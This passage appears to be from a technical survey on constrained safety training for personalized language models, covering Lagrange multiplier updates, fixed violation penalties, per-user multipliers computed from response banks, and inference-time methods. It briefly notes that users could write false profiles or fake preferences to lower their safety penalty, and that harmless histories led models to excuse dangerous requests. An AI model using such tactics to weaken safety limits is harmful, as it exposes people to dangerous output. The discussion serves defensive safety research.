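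A penalty that never falls, like the one in RePO, can't relax even when it should. Noise also raises it permanently. Suppose a user's true average equals the threshold, and each update estimates that average from 20 fresh responses with a standard error of 1.12. About half of the estimates will exceed the threshold by chance. If each of those adds 0.04 times the excess to the multiplier and the rest subtract nothing, the multiplier grows by about 0.018 per update at first, a rate of nearly 2 per 100 updates. The growth slows as the replies become safer than the limit requires. Users with the noisiest data would lose the most helpfulness.

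Damping changes the path of the multiplier and leaves its destination alone. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the plain update is what engineers call integral control, because the multiplier is a running total of past violations. Such a total responds late. Costs overshoot the limit, the multiplier climbs, costs fall well below the limit, and the cycle repeats. They add a term proportional to the current violation and another that depends on how fast the violation is changing:

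$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_I \textstyle\sum J + K_P\,J + K_D\,\Delta J\big)$$

The running total $\sum J$ also cannot fall below zero. In simulated robot tasks, the extra terms damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations. At a solution where the constraint binds, $J$ and its change are both zero, so the extra terms are also zero and do not reduce helpfulness.

With $K_I = 0.04$, $K_P = 0.1$ and no derivative term, the recipe user's multiplier is 0.42 after the first violating update, compared with 0.12 under the plain rule, and it passes 1 at the sixth update instead of the ninth. The proportional term also lowers the multiplier faster in the quiet period, from 1 to zero in six updates. Damping therefore speeds up both the recovery from missing data and the wrongful relaxation.

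The evidence for damping is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a different approach to safe reinforcement learning, compared PID updates with the ordinary Lagrangian method and found no significant difference after heavy tuning. On a simulated driving task, the PID version had a lower average safety cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against 64). Personal rewards would make tuning harder, since a value of $K_P$ that suits one user may be too weak for another whose rewards have a larger scale. Stooke and colleagues propose a way to make the method insensitive to the relative scales of reward and cost, which would help with this problem.

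### The dispute over learned multipliers

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues against learning multipliers at all, partly because the theory of dual updates guarantees safety only for an average over the successive policies that training produces, and nobody can meaningfully average the parameters of large language models. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, support the premise. Dual algorithms converge to the right objective value, but guaranteeing that the result meets the constraints requires choosing at random among all the policies visited in training. For a single user, that would mean picking a saved version of the model at random for each request, with the safe versions offsetting the unsafe ones. However, Hounie, Porras-Valenzuela and Ribeiro cite the same work for bounds on how far individual policies can be from meeting the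 constraints, which weakens the objection.

The alternative in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* is a fixed penalty $\Lambda$ on the violation alone:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \Lambda\,\max(J, 0)$$

The paper's theorem states that if rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, a penalty of at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$ keeps the violation to at most $\epsilon$ and gives at least as much reward as the best constrained policy. The proof assumes that the best constrained policy has a non-negative average reward, which Bradley-Terry scores do not ensure. Allowing for negative rewards doubles the required penalty. With rewards between −10 and 10, keeping a harm rate no more than 1 percentage point above its limit would then take a penalty of 2,000. This is the worst case, and the paper uses a moderate constant in practice.

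The paper separates the effect of the penalty from that of its label-trained classifier. Human evaluators judged the responses of four models.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Learned multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty on violations | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Learned multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty on violations | 93.6% | 90.3% |

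The fixed penalty raised the share of safe responses by 6 percentage points with the old cost model and by 18 with the new one. Switching to the new cost model raised it more, by 11 points without the fixed penalty and 23 with it. The prompts came from the paper's own evaluation set, and many were designed to expose the keyword errors that the new classifier corrects, so gains of this size may not carry over to other prompts.

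Another experiment compared a multiplier that varied between 3 and 10 with a fixed value of 30. With the varying multiplier, about half of the responses to jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around safety training) were unsafe. At 30, every response was safe, but many were much less helpful. The paper attributes the unsafe responses to unstable and weak enforcement by changing multipliers, but the comparison can't establish that because the varying multiplier never came near 30. The paper lists the choice of $\Lambda$ as a limitation, since the right value depends on the task, and calls for adaptive methods that remain stable.

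Ramirez and colleagues argue the opposite, that developers should state requirements as constraints instead of adding them to the loss with fixed weights. When a problem is not convex, there may be no weight that gives the constrained solution. In their example, they minimize $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit. Every fixed weight gives an end point of the range, which either breaks the limit or satisfies it but leaves $\cos x$ at its maximum. The best allowed point lies in between, and a multiplier with damped updates found it at every limit they tested.

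They also compared the two approaches on a small classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came close to the target, while 15 of 20 step sizes for a learned multiplier did. Accuracy was 84% with the learned multiplier and 74% with the closest fixed weight that met the requirement. Learning the multiplier added about 5% to the training time. Their third argument is about accountability. Lowering a weight relaxes a safety requirement but can look like routine tuning, whereas raising a threshold is a visible change. This is especially relevant to personalized training, where nobody could inspect a million weights.

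The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ramirez and colleagues criticize weights on the constraint function itself, which keep acting after the limit is met, and explicitly exempt penalties on violations. The fixed penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* is of the exempt kind. It also solves the same problem as a capped multiplier, because

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le\Lambda}\lambda J = \Lambda\max(J,0)$$

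In the two-user example, a violation penalty of 5 gives both A and B a harm rate of exactly 10%, since 5 exceeds both users' optimal multipliers. An ordinary weight of 5 on cost would give harm rates of 0.2% for A and 1.5% for B. A violation penalty of 2 leaves A at 10% and B at 23.2%, the same rates as capping the multiplier at 2.

For personal limits, a single fixed violation penalty, set above the largest multiplier that any user legitimately needs, could replace a million learned values. It doesn't depend on past updates, so the full penalty returns as soon as the measured average exceeds the limit. But it also disappears as soon as the average falls below the limit, so it protects the recipe user no better than a plain multiplier at zero. It is also more sensitive to noise. If a user's true average is at the threshold and each update uses 20 responses, about half of the updates apply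 the whole penalty and the rest apply none, whereas a learned multiplier smooths these errors over many updates. The fixed penalty looks like the better choice for most users on a common set of risky prompts, where a developer can sample enough responses to make the noise small. The developer would still have to know how large a multiplier the most demanding of them requires.

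## Computing or predicting each user's multiplier

A million multipliers are easy to store, since they take up four megabytes as 32-bit numbers. They are harder to learn through dual updates, because a user's multiplier changes only when that user's responses appear in a training batch. If each batch covers 128 different users, a run of 10,000 steps updates each multiplier about 1.3 times on average. With Safe RLHF's step size of 0.04 and a violation of 3 points, the plain dual update would move a multiplier by about 0.15 over the whole run, so nearly every multiplier would finish close to its starting value. A developer can avoid this by computing the multipliers before training starts.

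### Solving for one user's multiplier

For a given $\lambda$, the Gibbs distribution achieves the highest value that user $u$'s part of the Lagrangian can reach. That value is the dual function:

$$D_u(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[e^{(r_u(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\big]\Big] + \lambda d_u$$

The user's multiplier is the non-negative $\lambda$ that minimizes the dual function $D_u$. The slope of $D_u$ is the threshold $d_u$ minus the average cost of the Gibbs policy at $\lambda$. That cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so $D_u$ is convex. Its minimum is where the average cost equals the threshold, or at zero if the user's unpenalized model already meets the threshold.

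The formula needs samples only from the reference policy, so nobody has to train a model to evaluate it. Huang and colleagues use this to find multipliers from a stored bank of responses. For one user, the procedure would be:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the reference policy, and store them with their costs.
2. Score every stored response with the user's reward $r_u$.
3. For a trial value of $\lambda$, give each response the weight $e^{(r_u-\lambda c)/\beta}$, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one for each prompt.
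4. Compute the weighted average cost. Raise $\lambda$ if it is above $d_u$, lower it if it is below, and repeat.

In the two-user example, user B's reward is 3 points higher for a harmful response. If a prompt has ten stored responses and one is harmful, the harmful response has 69.1% of the weight at $\lambda=0$, 33.2% at $\lambda=1.5$, and the permitted 10% at $\lambda=3$.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, using 1,000 prompts, 128 responses to each, and the published Safe RLHF reward and cost models. They required the average cost to improve on the reference policy by a chosen margin, solved for the multiplier at eight margins from −1.4 to 5.4, and trained one language model for each multiplier. The safety improvement they computed from the stored responses closely matched the improvement in the trained models, which nearly met their constraints. They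 used the same cost model for training and measurement, so this result tests the optimization and not the cost model. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, their models were safer at any given level of helpfulness than those from the other methods they compared, including the released Safe RLHF model.

Their training stage could also be adapted for personalization. They drew pairs of responses, picked each winner at random with the Bradley-Terry probability for the combined score $r-\lambda c$, and ran DPO on these synthetic comparisons. A developer could label pairs separately for each user with $r_u-\lambda_u c$ and train one model with user embeddings on all of them in a single run, though no published experiment appears to have tried this.

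A variant of the method works without reward or cost models. It trains one model for helpfulness and another for safety, then uses the log-ratio of each model's probabilities to the reference policy's as the scores. P-RLHF already provides such a ratio for each user. The variant did slightly worse than the original. Huang and colleagues attribute this to log-ratios that didn't accurately reflect people's preferences.

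### When the stored responses mislead

In the same experiments, the estimated multiplier stabilized once the bank held about 600 prompts. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the estimate was too large, especially for strict margins. Huang and colleagues conclude that the number of responses per prompt deserves more attention than the number of prompts.

Reweighting can only move weight among the responses stored for each prompt, so a multiplier computed from few responses can be too high. Suppose the reference policy answers risky prompts harmfully half the time, and the limit is 2%. With four responses per prompt, all four are harmful for one prompt in 16, so the weighted harm rate cannot fall below 6.25% and no multiplier seems to meet the limit. With eight responses, the computed multiplier is about 0.5 too high, and the true harm rate is 1.2% instead of 2%.

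The error reverses when the limit is looser than the reference policy's harm rate, so a small bank can make the multiplier too low. Suppose B has a 20% ceiling, the reference rate is 10%, and the bank holds four responses per prompt. About two thirds of the prompts have no harmful response in the bank, so the calculation treats them as safe however much B wants harmful responses. The computed multiplier is 1.73 instead of 2.19, and B's true harm rate is 28.5%.

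The estimate also gets worse as the solution moves away from the reference policy. A useful measure of the distance is

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

which is 1 when the two policies are the same. With $K$ stored responses, the weighted average is about as precise as a plain average of $K/S$ responses. If the reference policy refuses a dangerous request 2% of the time and the solution refuses it 98% of the time, $S$ is about 48. A bank of 128 responses then does the work of fewer than three, because it contains only two or three refusals.

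Errors in the learned scores grow in the same way. Huang and colleagues prove that if the cost model's typical error on pairs of reference responses is $\varepsilon$, the trained model can miss its constraint by up to $\varepsilon(1+\sqrt S)/\sqrt 2$. This is $1.4\varepsilon$ at the reference policy and $5.6\varepsilon$ in the refusal example. Here $\varepsilon$ measures accuracy where the reference policy puts its probability, but a solution far from that policy relies on responses it rarely gives. Strict thresholds and large reward gaps increase the distance, so the estimates are least reliable for users with the strongest tastes.

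An error in the measured harm rate shifts the multiplier more when the limit is strict. In the two-user example, an error of one percentage point at a 10% limit shifts the multiplier by about 0.1, while an error of half a percentage point at a 1% limit shifts it by 0.4 to 0.7.

### The computation for a million users

All users share the reference policy, so the developer needs to generate responses to the common set of risky prompts and score their costs only once, and can then use them for every user.

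Solving for $\lambda$ is then fast. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* solved for the multiplier 10,000 times in about two minutes, using resampled versions of a bank of 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. At that speed, solving for a million users would take about three hours and 20 minutes.

Scoring the bank with a million different rewards takes the most computation. If each reward requires running a neural network on all 40,000 responses, the total is 40 billion runs. If $r_u$ is instead a weighted sum of a few features that all users share, as in methods that learn only a handful of numbers per person, the network computes the features just once per response. With eight features, scoring the bank for one user then takes only 320,000 multiplications.

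Solving directly for each user's multiplier therefore looks practical for rewards of this form. The developer can solve again whenever a user's reward changes, and the result does not depend on how many quiet updates came before.

### A model that predicts multipliers

Another approach replaces the list of multipliers with a function. *Approximate Heavily-Constrained Learning with Lagrange Multiplier Models* (Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, 2020) addresses problems with too many constraints to handle one by one, such as requiring a search engine to treat groups fairly in the results for every query. If queries arrive in a stream, each one appears in training once and its multiplier is updated once, so the constraints have almost no effect. The paper instead describes each constraint by a vector of features and trains a model to map the features to a multiplier.

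For users, let $z_u$ be the features of user $u$, such as the user's embedding, and let $\lambda_\gamma$ be a network with weights $\gamma$ and non-negative outputs. The problem becomes

$$\max_{\{\pi_u\}}\,\min_{\gamma}\; \sum_u w_u\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_u}[r_u] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_u\|\pi_0) - \lambda_\gamma(z_u)\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_u}[c] - d_u\big)\Big)$$

After each batch, the developer moves $\gamma$ in the direction that raises the penalty on violations:

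$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma + \eta \sum_u w_u\,(C_u - d_u)\,\nabla_\gamma \lambda_\gamma(z_u)$$

A network that computes multipliers is easy to train in the wrong direction, so its update must stay separate from the policy's. Each user's violation improves the predictions for similar users, and a new user gets a multiplier once the developer has that user's features.

The constraints that such a model enforces are easiest to see when it is linear. Suppose $\lambda_u = \sum_i M_{ui}\gamma_i$, where the features $M_{ui}$ are non-negative. Narasimhan and colleagues show that training then solves the ordinary constrained problem with one constraint for each parameter $\gamma_i$:

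$$\sum_u w_u\,M_{ui}\,(C_u - d_u) \le 0$$

Each of these constraints limits a weighted average over users. If the model gives everyone the same multiplier, the constraint is the shared budget. If every user has a separate feature, each user has their own constraint. In the version of P-RLHF that represents a person as a mixture of a few shared patterns, the model would enforce roughly one average constraint per pattern, however many users there were. Narasimhan and colleagues call this failing gracefully, because a model too simple to satisfy every constraint still satisfies averages of them.

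### What the guarantees cover

Their main theorem concerns an approximate equilibrium, in which neither the policy nor the multiplier model could gain much by changing alone. If the remaining gain, measured by $\varepsilon$, is small, the objective is within $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the best achievable and the violation is at most $G\sqrt\varepsilon + \varepsilon$, where $G$ is the range of the objective. For $G=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the bound still allows a violation of about 0.1, as large as the whole 10% limit in the examples. The guarantee applies to a random mixture of the models from training. Narasimhan and colleagues report that using only the last model often works, but not always.

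The multiplier model determines which measure of violation the theorem bounds. If the model can output only one value for everybody, the theorem bounds the average violation. If it can pick out exactly the violated constraints, the theorem bounds the sum of all violations. The bound on how well the constraints hold on new data depends on the complexity of the multiplier model, not on the number of constraints. This avoids testing each user separately, but the bound applies to the same aggregate measure and guarantees nothing for any individual user.

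In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Approximate Heavily-Constrained Learning with Lagrange Multiplier Models* (2020), one reviewer objects that people impose separate constraints because each one is necessary, while the method solves a different problem in which only aggregates of the constraints hold. The same reviewer notes that ordinary multiplier updates already take little computation, since each needs only the measured violation, and that a network adds more. Another reviewer points out that the paper's theorem largely assumes its conclusion, because it requires a model flexible enough to penalize any violation that occurs.

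Narasimhan and colleagues present case studies on fairness for intersections of groups such as race, gender and age, for noisy group labels, and for individual search queries. In the first, a three-layer multiplier model performed about as well as an earlier method that searches for the most violated constraint at every step. Both had a test error of 0.22, and the 95th-percentile violation was 0.03 for the multiplier model and 0.04 for the earlier method. Training the three-layer model took 33 minutes, compared with 31.7 for a linear one. On a large search dataset, training took 6.8 hours on average, compared with 6.2 for a simpler constrained method and 4.3 without constraints.

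The extra computation is therefore modest. But a 95th percentile leaves out the worst 5% of constraints, or 50,000 people if there are a million users.

### Unusual users and misleading features

Suppose 99 users gain 1 point from a harmful response and one user gains 6, and the multiplier model cannot distinguish that user from the others. With a 10% limit on the average rate of harmful responses, it assigns everyone a multiplier of about 1.1. This meets the average constraint exactly, but the 99 get harmful responses 9.2% of the time and the remaining user gets them 94% of the time. That user's own constraint would require a multiplier of 6. A smooth network causes the same problem less abruptly, because it gives an unusual user a multiplier close to those of the nearest typical users. Partial pooling has the same weakness.

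Features from outside the reward cause a different error. Most people who describe themselves as middle-aged accountants might need a multiplier of 1. If the model relies on profiles, a user with that profile and a gain of 3 then gets harmful responses 45% of the time. Anyone can write such a profile. Conversation histories are no safer, since harmless ones led models to excuse dangerous requests in experiments by Guo and colleagues.

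The dual function suggests better features for predicting the multiplier. For a given threshold, the multiplier depends only on the user's reward, the costs and the reference policy, so the most informative feature is how much more $r_u$ favours harmful responses than harmless ones on the common prompts. In the two-user example, the multiplier equals that gap. A user who pretends to dislike harmful responses during comparisons lowers both the predicted multiplier and the reward for harmful responses, and the two changes largely cancel. A user who controls a separate profile can lower the predicted multiplier without lowering that reward.

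Once a developer has computed this gap for a user, solving for the multiplier directly takes little more work. A prediction is then most useful as a temporary value for a new user, or when running the reward on the whole bank takes too much compute. For recommendations, Tkachenko, Dhaouadi and Jedidi solved for the multipliers of a sample of users directly and predicted the rest. This design would also suit language models if the developer checks predictions against direct solutions for the users who least resemble the sample.

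### Applying the multiplier while generating text

A developer can also leave the language model frozen and apply the multiplier when generating replies. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* does this with a method called LARA, which finds $\lambda$ from a bank of reference responses, as above. In its simplest form, best-of-$N$ sampling, LARA generates $N$ replies to each prompt and returns the one with the highest $r-\lambda c$. Other forms use the combined score to guide the choice of each word, but for these the multiplier is only a heuristic, because the theory concerns complete responses.

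The researchers tested best-of-20 sampling with Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, at several thresholds.

| Cost threshold | Multiplier | Average cost of the chosen replies |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none exists | – |

The replies met every achievable threshold by a small margin. Near the limit of what the frozen model can do, tightening the threshold by a quarter of a point raised the multiplier tenfold. This limit depends on the safest replies available, so it would be roughly the same for users with different rewards, and any user with a threshold close to it would have an unstable multiplier.

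On 1,024 test prompts, with a threshold of −4, best-of-20 sampling was more helpful than SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method based on DPO, and about as harmless, according to separate reward and cost models. Safe RLHF gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Most of the word-by-word forms were less helpful than the frozen model they started from.

Calibrating LARA for each user would require little beyond the shared bank and the user's reward. As with separate adapters, one user's multiplier would not affect another's, and a change to a user's threshold would take effect with the next reply. Most of the computation comes later, because each reply requires generating 20 candidates and scoring each with two models. The number of candidates should be at least the number of responses per prompt in the calibration bank. With fewer, according to the researchers, the multiplier would be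 poorly matched to the replies.

Repeating the resampling precaution mentioned earlier for each user would also be slow. The researchers take the 97.5th percentile of their 10,000 multipliers. At two minutes per user, doing this for a million users would take nearly four years on one such machine. With 100 resamples per user, it would take about two weeks, and a developer could divide the work among many machines.

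Best-of-$N$ sampling has a further problem when users have strong preferences, because it always returns the top-scoring reply, whereas the Gibbs distribution only makes that reply more likely. In the two-user example, 88% of batches of 20 candidates contain a harmful reply. A shared multiplier of 2.37 exceeds user A's gain of 1 but not user B's gain of 3, so A gets no harmful replies and B gets them 88% of the time, compared with 2.7% and 17.3% under the Gibbs distribution. With a separate multiplier, B's rate drops from 88% to zero as $\lambda$ passes 3, and no value gives a stable 10%.

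Real rewards and costs vary between responses, which smooths the jump. In the LARA experiments, the average cost changed gradually. A developer can avoid the problem by sampling one of the 20 candidates with probability proportional to $e^{(r_u-\lambda_u c)/\beta}$. Under the shared multiplier, B would then get harmful replies about 16.7% of the time, close to the exact rate.

### Multipliers for single prompts

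One multiplier per user still lets safe replies offset harmful ones. Boero and colleagues study the opposite extreme, in which every data point has its own constraint and multiplier. They show that the best multiplier for a point is

$$\lambda^*(z) = \frac{P^*_\lambda(z)}{\mathcal{D}(z)}$$

where $P^*_\lambda(z)$ measures how much the achievable objective depends on the constraint at $z$, and $\mathcal{D}(z)$ is the probability of drawing that point. A large multiplier therefore marks a case that is rare but influential.

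A sample is also most likely to miss these cases. In one of their examples, the task is to choose the largest number that does not exceed any value of a random quantity $x$, which ranges from 0 to 1. The right answer is 0, but a learner with $N$ samples picks the smallest value among them. If $x$ is uniform, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. If values near zero are extremely rare, it shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log N$, even though the samples estimate the average of $x$ accurately in both cases. For a language model, the counterpart is a rare kind of request that determines how cautious the model must be.

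Boero and colleagues address this by clipping the multipliers at a cap $\gamma$. As with capped users, this relaxes constraints at a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit of violation. A linear penalty tends to relax only a few constraints, so the relaxation is sparse. A lower cap reduces sampling error by making the solution depend less on rare points, but it also relaxes more constraints.

They tested this on a classifier that predicts whether a team of AI agents will solve a coding task from one of two benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval. Far fewer of the training examples came from HumanEval. They required the prediction error on every example to stay below a limit, and compared this with ordinary training on the average error. The constrained method gave the HumanEval examples larger multipliers. With clipping at 1, accuracy on HumanEval rose by 10.0% relative to ordinary training, while accuracy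 on MBPP fell by 0.7%. The average loss on MBPP rose by 41.1%, but mostly on examples that the classifier still got right.

The experiment supports the claim that individual constraints help rare groups. It is weaker evidence about harm, because a slightly worse prediction on an easy coding task does almost no damage, while a relaxed safety limit on a rare prompt might do more.

A stored bank would let a developer compute such multipliers for one user's prompts without training a network, because the Gibbs distribution treats each prompt separately. The pathogen researcher from the discussion of thresholds had a gain of 1 on pathogen prompts and 3 on all others. A single multiplier gave harm rates of 2.7% on pathogen prompts and 17.3% on the others. Multipliers of 1 and 3 would hold the harm rate at 10% on both kinds of prompt, so safe replies on one could no longer offset harmful replies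 on the other.

Each per-prompt estimate would rest on the responses to one prompt, however, so it would need a larger bank of responses than a user-level multiplier. If all the stored responses to a prompt are harmful, the computed multiplier would grow without bound. Clipping would keep it finite but would also relax the cost limit on that prompt, so the developer should first sample more responses or add a refusal to the bank.
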